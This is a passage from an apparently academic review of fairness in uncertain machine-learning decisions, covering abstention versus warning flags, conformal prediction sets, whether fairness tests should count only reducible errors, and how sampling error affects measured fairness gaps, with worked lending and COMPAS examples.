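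On a second set of images, showing objects in six settings, the top-answer score reduced the shortfall for only two of the three models and raised error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. The score that compares two answers did not do clearly worse there than the even-handed system. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a confidence score makes coverage more equal but reduces accuracy. A developer who reports more equal coverage should therefore check that the new score does better than noise, which it failed to do for one model on the second set.

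*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predicted students' answers and abstained on about 20% of them. The abstention rate was nearly even by gender, at 19% to 22% for female students, male students and those who gave no gender. It varied more by age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this difference mostly to harder questions. These figures don't measure how accurate the models were on the remaining answers.

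*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence has a disparate impact on very small subgroups. It proposes deciding uncertain cases in these subgroups by consistency with the broader subgroups that contain them. This resembles shrinkage and probably shares its weakness when a small subgroup differs from the broader one.

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

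The bank could show an uncertain prediction to the loan officer with a warning instead of hiding it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares hiding predictions ("selective abstention") with flagging them ("selective friction") under UK law. In both approaches, the system intervenes when the entropy of the predicted probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.97 bits, for example, covers probabilities between about 0.40 and 0.60. Under selective friction, a yellow flag appears beside these predictions.

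The first of two hypothetical cases is consumer credit, where poor or distorted records may make predictions more uncertain for groups that lenders used to exclude. If the bank withholds those predictions, applicants from these groups will more often wait longer and depend on an individual officer's judgement, while other applicants who are just as creditworthy get a faster and more consistent decision. The officer also loses a prediction that may still have been useful.

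A warning keeps everyone in the same process, but an officer may ignore it and follow a biased prediction. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that an officer will refuse an applicant when the flagged prediction favours approval, perhaps out of prejudice or distrust of the prediction. An officer could also help an applicant with little credit history by overruling an uncertain refusal. But Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged.

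In the second case, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and chooses between a strict and a light sentence. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the score was not the sole basis for the decision and the report carried five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and tend to anchor on the score they have seen.

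Sargeant and colleagues conclude that withholding uncertain predictions or flagging them with a warning could amount to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as proportionate. They consider the warning easier to justify because it keeps the prediction and doesn't divert people into a separate process. A bank that withholds predictions would have to explain why it didn't instead use a warning, recalibrate its model or set a different threshold for each group.

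They also think a warning better supports the "meaningful human involvement" that matters in UK data protection law. An officer who almost always agrees with the model has little real involvement, so they recommend recording the reasons for each decision.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer flagging uncertain predictions to withholding them, but only conditionally, because flags could themselves be unlawful if they led loan officers to refuse more applicants from a protected group. The argument against withholding also seems weaker in sentencing than in credit. Sargeant and colleagues accept that an unaided human decision is the baseline in criminal justice, so withholding a prediction less obviously puts a defendant at a disadvantage.

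Both approaches also depend on a threshold that selects the right cases, and entropy measures only how close an estimate is to 0.5. An estimate of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.81 bits whether it is based on four past loans or 400, so a threshold of 0.97 bits would flag neither. Biased labels can also prevent an uncertain case from being flagged. If officers have recorded 30% of group B's repaid loans as defaults, an applicant from that group with a true repayment chance of 0.55 gets an estimate of 0.385. The bank would refuse this applicant without flagging the case, although an accurate estimate would have triggered a flag.

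### How people respond

No one, including Sargeant and colleagues, has tested how a warning affects the quality of lending or sentencing decisions. The closest experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), favours withholding the prediction. People judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using 80 images on which an AI system had deferred to humans. For each image, they saw the system's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both or neither. Their accuracy improved significantly when they saw the notice without the prediction. Loan officers have different information and incentives, so the result may not apply to them, but it casts doubt on the assumption that people decide better with an uncertain prediction than with none.

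However, people can decide differently when a prediction is withheld than when they work alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model estimated the likelihood of three possible causes, and in one arm the system withheld its wrong predictions and notified the clinician that it was deferring. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the system classified a prediction as potentially harmful.

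| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions stopped them from causing unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups formally.

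Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real system would have to rely on uncertainty instead and would withhold more correct predictions. The study compared withholding predictions with showing them without a warning. It did not compare patient groups, but if a model abstained more often on one group, that group's members would presumably be at greater risk of missed treatments.

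### Prediction sets and equal coverage

A model can also express uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Suppose the bank predicts whether a borrower will pay on time, pay late or default. For an easy case the list might contain only "on time", and for a harder one two or all three outcomes. In conformal prediction, the bank constructs these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage, a term also used for how often a model decides.

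The bank sets aside some past loans not used for training. For each one, it calculates a score that is high when the model gave the actual outcome a low probability, such as one minus that probability. With 99 loans and a target of 90%, the bank uses the 90th smallest score as its cut-off. The set for a new applicant contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85 and the model gives probabilities of 0.70 for on time, 0.20 for late and 0.10 for default, the scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, so the set contains on time and late.

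The method guarantees that

P(true outcome is in the set) ≥ 0.90

for any model, provided that new applicants come from the same population as the loans set aside. But the guarantee is an average over everyone. If group B made up 1% of applicants, the bank could meet it with sets that were right for 91% of group A and for nobody in group B.

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, therefore propose equal coverage, in which the guarantee applies to each protected group separately. The bank can achieve this by calculating a cut-off for each group from that group's own records. They argue that this shows decision-makers accurately how uncertain the model's predictions are for each group. If the model predicts poorly for a small group, that group's prediction sets or ranges will be wider, and the bank will see that it needs more data or better features.

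Romano and colleagues tested the idea on a US survey of 15,656 people, using a neural network to predict how much medical care each person used. The outcome is a number, so the method gives a range instead of a list. With one cut-off for everyone, the ranges contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate cut-offs brought both figures to about 90%, but the ranges then averaged 2.74 units wide for non-white people and 3.15 for white people. Romano and colleagues accept that some might consider the unequal widths unfair, but they argue that analysts should find out why the model is less precise for one group, and that hiding the difference would make them less likely to do so.

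Equal coverage is harder to achieve for a small group. If the bank set aside 50 of its 100 loans to group B, coverage for B would typically differ from the method's average by about four percentage points. If it set aside 5,000 loans to group A, coverage for A would typically be within about half a point of that average. The guarantee also applies only to recorded outcomes, so it doesn't protect against biased labels.

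*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes another standard, equal coverage across groups among people with the same true outcome, and finds that it is generally incompatible with equal coverage for whole groups.

### When people use the sets

A loan officer can't both approve and refuse an applicant, so when a prediction set includes both outcomes, someone has to choose one. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how well people make such choices. Their 600 participants were given three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, identifying it from a short biography, and identifying the emotion in a recorded voice. Some participants worked without a prediction set, and others saw one of three types, each meant to include the correct answer 90% of the time.

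The last column of the table compares how much the sets helped with different groups. Each value is the improvement in the odds of a correct answer for the group that benefited most, divided by the improvement for the group that benefited least, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task and groups | Type of set | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, age | One cut-off | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
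| | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Chosen average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, gender | One cut-off | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Chosen average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices, gender | One cut-off | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Chosen average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, equal coverage led to a less equal benefit than a single cut-off. Raising coverage for a group that is harder to predict means listing more answers in its sets, while sets for an easier group can be shorter, and shorter sets help people more. In the photograph task, equal-coverage sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for the youngest group and lowered them by 9% for the oldest, although the decrease was not statistically significant.

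Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the average size of the sets instead. The evidence against equal coverage is more consistent than the evidence for this alternative. In the biography task, sets built to a chosen average size were almost exactly the same size for men and women, yet their benefit was as unequal as that of the equal-coverage sets. Many results for individual groups were also not statistically significant, and the participants were recruited online, not professionals making real decisions.

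*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five kinds of prediction set and four datasets, using language models in place of human participants. On every dataset, methods with smaller differences in set size between groups tended to benefit the groups more equally, while methods with smaller differences in coverage tended to benefit them less equally. The results with language models matched those with people on which of two methods was less fair, but not on how much less fair it was. In the voice task, equal-coverage sets helped one group 28% more than the other when people used them, and 79% more when a language model did.

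Equal size is not enough, because sets that always listed every answer would be equal in size but useless. Liu and colleagues tested a method that limits the size of each set. It gave the most equal benefits on two datasets, but its sets were larger than most and improved accuracy less. They prefer a method that calculates separate cut-offs for clusters of similar answers, not for groups of people, because it better balanced equal benefit with usefulness.

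When a bank predicts only repayment or default, a prediction set containing both outcomes gives the officer no more information than an abstention would. If the model is less accurate for group B, equal coverage will usually require more of these sets for B. More of B's applicants would then depend on the officer's unaided judgement, which is the disadvantage Sargeant and colleagues see in withholding predictions.

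## Whether fairness tests should count only errors that can be reduced

A bank can make more mistakes about one group than another even when it knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan. Some have strong files and a 0.8 chance of repaying, and the rest have weak files and a 0.4 chance. The bank approves only the strong files.

| | Strong files | Weak files | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | False negative rate |
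|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 750 | 250 | 600 | 100 | 14% |
| Group B | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 33% |

The 19-point gap comes from noise. The bank can't tell which applicants with weak files would repay, and group B has more of these applicants. More loan records would not narrow the gap. To equalize the rates, the bank would have to approve about 286 group B applicants with weak files, about 171 of whom would default, or refuse about 167 group A applicants with strong files.

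### The argument for ignoring noise

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi oppose such changes in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some errors come from noise, and no better model or larger sample would remove them. Others come from model uncertainty and could be reduced.
2. Methods that equalize total error rates treat both kinds alike, so they may change the decisions of people whose cases are clear.
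3. Changing clear cases to balance errors that nobody could have avoided is hard to justify.
4. Fairness methods should therefore equalize only the errors due to model uncertainty.

They illustrate this with artificial data on which two models are each 80% accurate. One model's false positive rate is 32 percentage points higher for the first group, and the other's is 25 points higher for the second. Equalizing the rates with a conventional method lowers accuracy to 68%, partly because it rejects people who clearly should be approved.

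The argument is about remedies and is weaker when applied to tests. A bank could agree not to change clear cases and still count the 19-point gap as a problem that needs another solution.

### Choosing among models at random

Ali and colleagues look for the errors that come from model uncertainty by finding cases where models that are almost as accurate as the best one disagree. They call these cases ambiguous. They then assign each model a probability and, for each new case, use those probabilities to draw at random the model that decides it.

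The probabilities are chosen to balance the groups' errors in ambiguous cases. If FNR_g(m) is the false negative rate of model *m* for the ambiguous cases in group *g*, the bank picks weights w_m that add up to 1 and minimise

|Σ_m w_m (FNR_B(m) − FNR_A(m))|.

Suppose a bank has two models. In ambiguous cases, the first model's false negative rate is 12 points higher for group B, and the second's is 6 points higher for group A. If the bank uses the second model twice as often as the first in these cases, the expected gap is zero. But if every model has a higher false negative rate for group B, no mix of models can remove the gap, and the bank can only favour the model with the smallest gap.

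The draw changes nothing when the models agree. In ambiguous cases, it gives most people some chance of a good outcome, which Ali and colleagues consider better than a fixed refusal from one model. As with random exploration in lending, two people with identical files may get different decisions.

There are two ways to search for the competing models. The quick search trains accurate models while limiting how much they can agree with the best one. The thorough search looks for the most accurate model that reverses the decision on each training case. Both keep only models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. This tolerance was one percentage point on real data.

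The method worked well on artificial data in which model uncertainty was confined to a few sparse clusters. With the quick search, it removed a 46-point gap in false positive rates among ambiguous cases and kept accuracy at 89%. Equalizing all false positive rates lowered accuracy to 77%.

### Results on COMPAS

The COMPAS test used seven features of 5,287 Black and white defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. A false positive is a defendant who the model predicted would reoffend but who did not. The table gives the false positive rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

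| Search | Model | All cases | Agreed cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (12% of cases ambiguous) | Most accurate model | 19 | 23 | −8 |
| | Conventional fair model | −2 | 9 | −83 |
| | Random mixture | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Thorough (50% ambiguous) | Most accurate model | 19 | 24 | 11 |
| | Conventional fair model | −2 | 24 | −34 |
| | Random mixture | 14 | 24 | 1 |

With the thorough search, the mixture nearly eliminated the gap in ambiguous cases but reduced the overall gap only from 19 points to 14. The gap in false negative rates, which were higher for white defendants, also fell from 15 points to 3 in ambiguous cases but only from 33 to 26 overall. The models agreed about most of the people who accounted for the gap, and the method does not change those decisions.

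The overall gap grew slightly with the quick search. The most accurate model had been harsher on white defendants in ambiguous cases, which partly offset its harsher treatment of Black defendants elsewhere. The mixture removed that offset. These figures are imprecise because only about 160 of the roughly 1,300 people in the test set were ambiguous cases, or around 40 in each category of race and outcome.

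The COMPAS results give little support to the second premise. The conventional fair model almost closed the overall gap while losing at most one point of accuracy. With the thorough search, its gap among agreed cases was the same as the most accurate model's, so it apparently changed few of those decisions. It narrowed the overall gap by overcompensating in ambiguous cases, where its false positive rate was 34 points higher for white defendants.

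The dispute here is about whether ambiguous cases should make up for a gap among agreed ones. Using them this way is unfair to white defendants with ambiguous cases if that gap is only noise, but it may be a crude correction if the records exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose.

The premise has more support in New York's stop-and-search data, where equalizing false positive rates cut accuracy from 75% to 65%. With the thorough search, the mixture kept accuracy at 73% but reduced the gap in ambiguous cases only from 25 points to 18.

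### Biased labels among agreed cases

Ali and colleagues attribute errors to noise when all the nearly best models in a flexible enough family make the same decision about a case. Their reasoning, which assumes the labels are correct, is that the data then determine the decision, so any remaining error must be due to chance.

If loan officers mislabel group B's repaid loans, as in the earlier examples, models trained on enough records will all refuse some of the same good borrowers, so the procedure will treat those cases as clear. Biased policing affects who is rearrested, so it could also explain part of the large gap among COMPAS cases on which the models agree. Comparing models trained on the same records can't show how much.

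The researchers tested the procedure with wrong labels by flipping up to 20% of the labels in their artificial data. It kept identifying the same sparse regions as ambiguous, while the conventional method misclassified many more people. But the researchers flipped labels at random across both groups, which adds noise rather than label bias. If the wrong labels had been concentrated in one group, identifying the same regions as before would have been a weakness.

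Counting only reducible errors can be defended on the grounds that equalizing total error rates relies on the same faulty labels. This defence is fair when nothing is known about the true outcomes, but it fails in the setting Blum and Stangl studied, where the groups truly repay at equal rates and good borrowers are mislabelled at random.

Suppose that, in the loan example described earlier, officers mislabel 40% of the repaid loans in group B as defaults. Of the 500 people in the group whom the bank should approve, the records then show 210 as repaying and 290 as defaulting. Approving all 500 adds 80 recorded errors among 2,000 cases, or four percentage points. If the models must treat these 500 people alike, no model within one point of the lowest recorded error rate will approve them, so the random mixture refuses them all. Equal opportunity applied to every case would still lead the bank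 to approve them, but only because it changes decisions in cases that look clear.

### Whether noise is really irreducible

Even when the labels are right, noise depends on which features the bank records, as the earlier example of rent payments showed. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, divide an outcome into

outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from better labels + gain from better features + ε,

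and count only ε as aleatoric. Nobody can measure ε directly, so researchers can't know how close they are to the limit. This classification also treats errors from faulty labels as epistemic. If it is right, the principle of equalizing epistemic errors would cover label bias, even though the procedure for finding such errors misses it.

Suppose rent records show that, of the 500 people in group B with weak files, 250 have a repayment chance of 0.7 and 250 have a chance of 0.1. If the bank approves the first 250, the group's false negative rate falls from 33% to 4%. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible in practice, given a chosen model, from uncertainty that is irreducible according to the underlying theory. Noise in lending is often irreducible only in practice, so it supports the argument's first premise less than a coin toss would.

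The best reply is that features the bank doesn't yet have can't help it decide today. Without the rent records, approving more applicants with weak files means lending to three who default for every two who repay. Collecting the records makes more sense than equalizing errors without them. But this is a reason to respond to noise differently, not to leave it out of the test. If the bank ignored the gap in the first table, it would lose the evidence that its features worked poorly for group B. Kuzucu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing both kinds of uncertainty across groups.

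Adding features has drawbacks too. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, give the example of a medical model that compares each patient with similar past patients. If it uses the patient's height and weight in every year of life, it will find fewer close matches. With only 100 loans to group B, the bank faces the same problem. Recording rent would reduce noise but leave fewer past loans for each kind of applicant, which would increase model uncertainty. Yan and Rahal add that more detailed data raise questions of privacy and consent.

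### How the choice of models moves the line

The procedure also depends on which family of models the bank considers. If the family is too simple, all its models may share an error, such as the earlier underestimate for seasonal workers in group B, and the procedure will treat that error as noise. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a sufficiently complex family, but their main tests on real data used linear models, partly because such models' decisions are easier to explain.

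Such a mistake would also be aleatoric under one of the schools of thought that *Position* describes. On that view, a bank could exclude an error from its fairness test by refusing to consider better models.

A very flexible family of models creates the opposite problem, because it can reverse almost any single decision with little loss of accuracy. The share of ambiguous cases also depends on the tolerance for lost accuracy and on the search method. On artificial data, raising the tolerance from three points to nine increased the share from 26% to 51% with the thorough search. In COMPAS, changing only the search method raised the share from 12% to 50%.

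Agreement can also hide the fact that there is no relevant data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose a bank has lent only to salaried members of group B. The group's seasonal workers either all repay or all default, and the bank does not know which. The standard entropy measure puts model uncertainty about a seasonal worker at one bit. The outcome of a single loan to a seasonal worker would remove that uncertainty, but a million more loans to salaried borrowers would not reduce it.

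Young therefore proposes three categories of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more data of the same kind can reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. If seasonal workers repaid either 90% or 10% of the time, one loan would not establish which rate was correct, but each trial loan would cut Young's upper bound on the remaining uncertainty by 40%. Young also proves that, under some forms of training, an ensemble's members come to agree fully even though uncertainty of the third kind remains.

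The random mixture is built by deliberately searching for models that would decide differently, whereas an ensemble relies on disagreement appearing by chance. No past loan is evidence against a model that approves seasonal workers, so a search through a flexible family of models might reveal the bank's ignorance. But the thorough search reverses decisions on training cases one at a time, so it could still miss seasonal workers from group B, because the training data contain none.

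The bank could limit arbitrary choices by fixing the family and the tolerance in advance and reporting results for several of each. Ali and colleagues leave the tolerance to experts on the task, which is reasonable but means that which errors count is partly a matter of policy. An article from the Prindle Institute (2021), discussing work by Karaca, observes that weighting errors differently is a moral judgement. Giving zero weight to every error in an agreed case is also a moral judgement.

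### Discrimination in the data and in the model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) use the same two adjectives in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* but define them differently. They ask how accurate a model could possibly be while meeting a given standard of fairness. Aleatoric discrimination is the limit that the data distribution imposes on every model, however much data and computing power a developer has. Epistemic discrimination is how far an actual model falls short of that limit.

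We can calculate the limit for the bank in the first table. With no fairness constraint, approving only strong files gives the right decision for 72.5% of applicants. If the false negative rates must be equal and the bank may use group membership, its most accurate option is to also approve 286 of group B's weak files, which gives an accuracy of 69.6%. If it may not use group membership, it must approve strong and weak files at the same rate. The most accurate way to do that is to approve everyone, which lowers accuracy to 65%. If the bank may use group membership and its fair model has an accuracy of 68%, the model has 1.6 points of epistemic discrimination. No change to the model could recover the 2.9 points between 69.6% and 72.5% while keeping the false negative rates equal.

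Real data allow far too many possible models to check one by one, so Wang and colleagues describe a model by how often it makes each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, this takes eight numbers. Their algorithm looks for the eight numbers that give the highest accuracy while meeting the fairness standard.

Most sets of eight numbers don't correspond to any real model. For example, perfect predictions are impossible if the features are only weakly related to the outcome. The researchers rule out impossible sets with a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. It implies here that predictions can't be more informative about group and outcome than the features they come from. This gives infinitely many constraints, so the algorithm starts with none of them, finds the one that its current answer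 violates most, adds it and solves again. When the researchers left these constraints out, the estimated limit on accuracy was close to 100%.

The algorithm gives an upper bound on the limit, and any existing fair model gives a lower bound. The two bounds were close on COMPAS, the Adult income data, German credit records and a survey of American high-school students. Starting from a nearly optimal model, two leading fairness methods achieved almost the best possible trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more methods for these overused datasets will bring diminishing returns.

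The researchers then erased each of a woman's features in Adult with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, and each of a man's with a probability of 10%. They filled each gap with the feature's most common value. They did the same in COMPAS, with Black defendants in place of women and white defendants in place of men. As one group lost more information, the limit on accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy that an existing fairness method could achieve.

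The finding that little epistemic discrimination remains shows that existing methods do well with plentiful data, but leaves open how they do with scarce data. To exclude estimation error, the researchers treated each dataset as the whole population, training models on all of it and drawing the test cases from the same records. This removes the uncertainty a bank faces when it has only 100 loans to group B. The researchers also took the recorded labels as given when calculating the limit, so any bias in them becomes part of the distribution.

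The two approaches lead to nearly opposite priorities. Ali and colleagues set aside the aleatoric part because they consider it irreducible. Wang and colleagues see most of the remaining work there, since no choice of algorithm will remove it but better data might. In their example of missing values, the discrimination counts as aleatoric even though anyone with the complete records could undo it. On COMPAS, however, the results are compatible. Ali and colleagues find most of the error-rate gap in cases where good models agree, and Wang and colleagues find that better fairness algorithms have little left to gain. Both results suggest looking for the source of the gap in the records and in the lives of the people they describe.

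### Who should bear the risk

The most direct objection to ignoring noise is that a borrower who would have repaid loses the loan whether noise or a poor model caused the refusal. The best reply is that a borrower can lose out without being wronged. The bank did the borrower no wrong if it used the best available model, but it may have if it could easily have used a better one.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses a thought experiment by Brian Hedden that supports this reply. Everyone has some objective chance of committing a crime, and an algorithm computes each chance exactly. People are then sorted into two rooms, one of which happens to contain more high-risk people. The rooms will have different false positive and false negative rates, yet the algorithm would have treated each person the same in either room. In a similar example from Long, a teacher grades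 two classes by the same fallible criteria, and one class happens to have written better papers.

Error rates can also be equal when treatment is unfair. Suppose a jury convicts Black defendants on weaker evidence than white ones, while prosecutors bring more cases against Black people who are clearly innocent. Those easy acquittals lower the share of innocent Black defendants who are convicted, and can make it equal to the share for innocent white defendants. A Black defendant could still complain that the jury would have been more lenient with a white defendant facing the same evidence.

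*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* therefore proposes comparing individuals' risks of error instead of groups' error rates. Its principle is that a protected characteristic should not cause anyone to face a greater risk of misclassification. Suppose a model relies on age, and members of one religion are younger on average because of patterns of immigration. Their religion didn't make them younger, so the principle isn't violated. But if a model relies on income, and discrimination by employers lowers a minority's income, then being in that minority causes its members' greater risk, which violates the principle.

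On this view, noise can be unfair, depending on why it differs between groups. If group B has more weak files because employers shut its members out of steady jobs, its good borrowers can complain that they run a greater risk of refusal because of their group, even though every estimate is exact. They have no such complaint if the difference has nothing to do with group membership, as in Hedden's rooms. The error-rate table is the same in both cases, so the bank can't use its data or a comparison of models to tell which case it is in.

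The principle may be too broad, since the paper would apply it even if a group's lower income came from cultural preferences rather than discrimination. Sex and race influence so much of a person's life that few useful features would fall outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises the underlying question of whether model builders must only ensure their data are accurate and representative, or must also worry about accurate data that perpetuate unfairness. If accuracy is all that matters, it is easy to defend fairness tests that ignore errors caused by real noise.

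Other philosophers describe the problem in terms of risk. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and Morally Permissible Risk Imposition*, Holm and Loi analyse the COMPAS dispute using the ethics of imposing risks on people. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) suggests that the right to be "treated as an individual" is an entitlement to a fair distribution of the law's burdens and benefits. For both, whether an error could have been avoided is at most part of the question. It also matters who benefits from a system that makes such errors and who is harmed by them.

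Cen and Raghavan reach a similar position by considering harm. They argue that a decision-maker should inflict serious harm on a person only when sufficiently certain that the decision rule suits that person, and that both reducible and irreducible uncertainty lower this certainty. Their extreme example is a rule that would confine newborn babies for life if it predicted that they would commit murder. Even a model that used everything knowable at birth could not justify this, mainly because the irreducible uncertainty about how a person's life will go is so great.

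They also point out that some noise reflects a person's own freedom. A college that predicts an applicant's grades from those of similar past students in effect holds the applicant responsible for how those students performed. Under their proposal, the decision-maker has to show that a harmful decision was justified, and the person affected doesn't have to prove it wrong. Unavoidable errors can still count under this proposal, but it doesn't require equal error rates.

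This approach would also change what happens in ambiguous cases. Cen and Raghavan say that a rule that flips a coin should not be used in a high-stakes decision such as sentencing, even when it happens to be right. The random mixture is better than a coin, since every model in it is almost as accurate as the best one, but chance still decides some cases. A court could instead treat every defendant in these cases as low-risk. The false positive rate in ambiguous cases would then be zero and the false negative rate 100% for both races, so the gaps there would disappear without random choice. The harm would fall on the victims of any crimes that a stricter decision would have prevented. In COMPAS, the 24-point gap in false positive rates among cases where the models agree would remain.

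## How certain a measured fairness gap is

A group with few training examples usually has few test cases too, because both come from the same records. If the bank sets aside 30% of its loans for testing, it has 3,000 test loans from group A and 30 from group B. The false positive rate depends only on borrowers who defaulted. If a fifth of borrowers default, that leaves 600 in A and six in B, so changing one of those six decisions moves B's rate by about 17 percentage points.

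### What an interval shows about a gap

Suppose a court uses a tool that rates defendants as high-risk or low-risk, and an assessor compares its false positive rates. Among 1,000 people in group A who had no later arrest, the tool rated 100 high-risk, or 10%. Among 50 such people in group B, it rated nine high-risk, or 18%. The measured gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 50) ≈ 0.055.

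A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about −3 to +19 points. Over many samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true gap, although the method is less accurate for small groups. Group B contributes 97% of the variance, so testing a million more people from group A would hardly narrow the interval.

Because the interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the gap. But the interval also includes 18 points, so the result isn't evidence that the tool is fair. If the true rates were 10% and 18%, a sample of this size would give an interval that includes zero about 70% of the time, so this test would usually miss a real gap of 8 points.

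How many people would settle the matter? Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard formula for detecting a difference between two error rates, ε₁ and ε₂:

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

Here z_α depends on how often the test may raise a false alarm, and z_β on how often it may miss a real difference. For rates of 10% and 18%, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 1,000 people in group A, around 200 in group B would be enough.

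Small gaps take far more people to detect. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues calculate how many people per group a test would need for a stricter 90% chance of detecting a gap. For a face recognition system that failed on 35% of Asian women and 20% of Asian men, the test would need 154 people per group. For another system, which failed on 6.6% of Black women and 6.2% of Black men, it would need 88,612.

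An audit may find no disparity because it includes too few people. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that it can also find none because none exists or because it examined the wrong features. On synthetic patient data, their tool for diagnosing the source of a disparity classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong proxy features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity, and nothing in its output indicated the failure.

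### Why many small groups look unequal

With two groups, sampling error can make the measured gap too large or too small. But an assessor who records only the size of the gap, and not which group has the higher rate, will overstate it on average. Even if the tool's actual false positive rate were 10% in both groups, the size of the measured gap would average between 3 and 4 percentage points.

Sampling error produces larger gaps between the best and worst groups when more groups are compared. Suppose a model is right for 80% of people in each of 100 groups, and an assessor tests 50 people from each. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, and the best and worst groups will typically be about 28 points apart, even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

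Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward bias affects all the common summaries of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups. For the variance between groups, they give its exact size:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors.

The assessor can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance. In the example, the average squared standard error is 0.80 × 0.20 / 50 = 0.0032, which accounts for all of the expected measured variance.

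Putting an interval around the corrected figure is harder. The obvious method, resampling people within each group and recalculating the variance each time, adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the data, so the assessor has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 100 groups. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

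| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the conclusion on the Adult income data. Without it, a model's true positive rate appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups, with intervals that excluded zero. With both corrections, the intervals included zero. American Indian and Eskimo people made up only 0.9% of the test set, and people over 85 about 0.1%. An assessor could avoid the bias by dropping such small groups, but Lum and colleagues warn that this may marginalise them further.

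### Borrowing strength and testing small intersections

A hierarchical Bayesian model keeps the small groups and uses the others to improve their estimates. It treats the groups' true rates as draws from a common distribution, whose average and spread it estimates from all the groups together. Suppose the court's tool has an average false positive rate of 11% across many groups, with a true standard deviation of 4 points between them. Group B's own rate of 18% has a standard error of 5.4 points, so its weight is

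4² / (4² + 5.4²) ≈ 0.35,

and the combined estimate is 0.35 × 18% + 0.65 × 11%, or about 13.5%. The 95% range for B's rate narrows from 7–29% to about 7–20%, and the estimated gap falls from 8 points to about 3.5.

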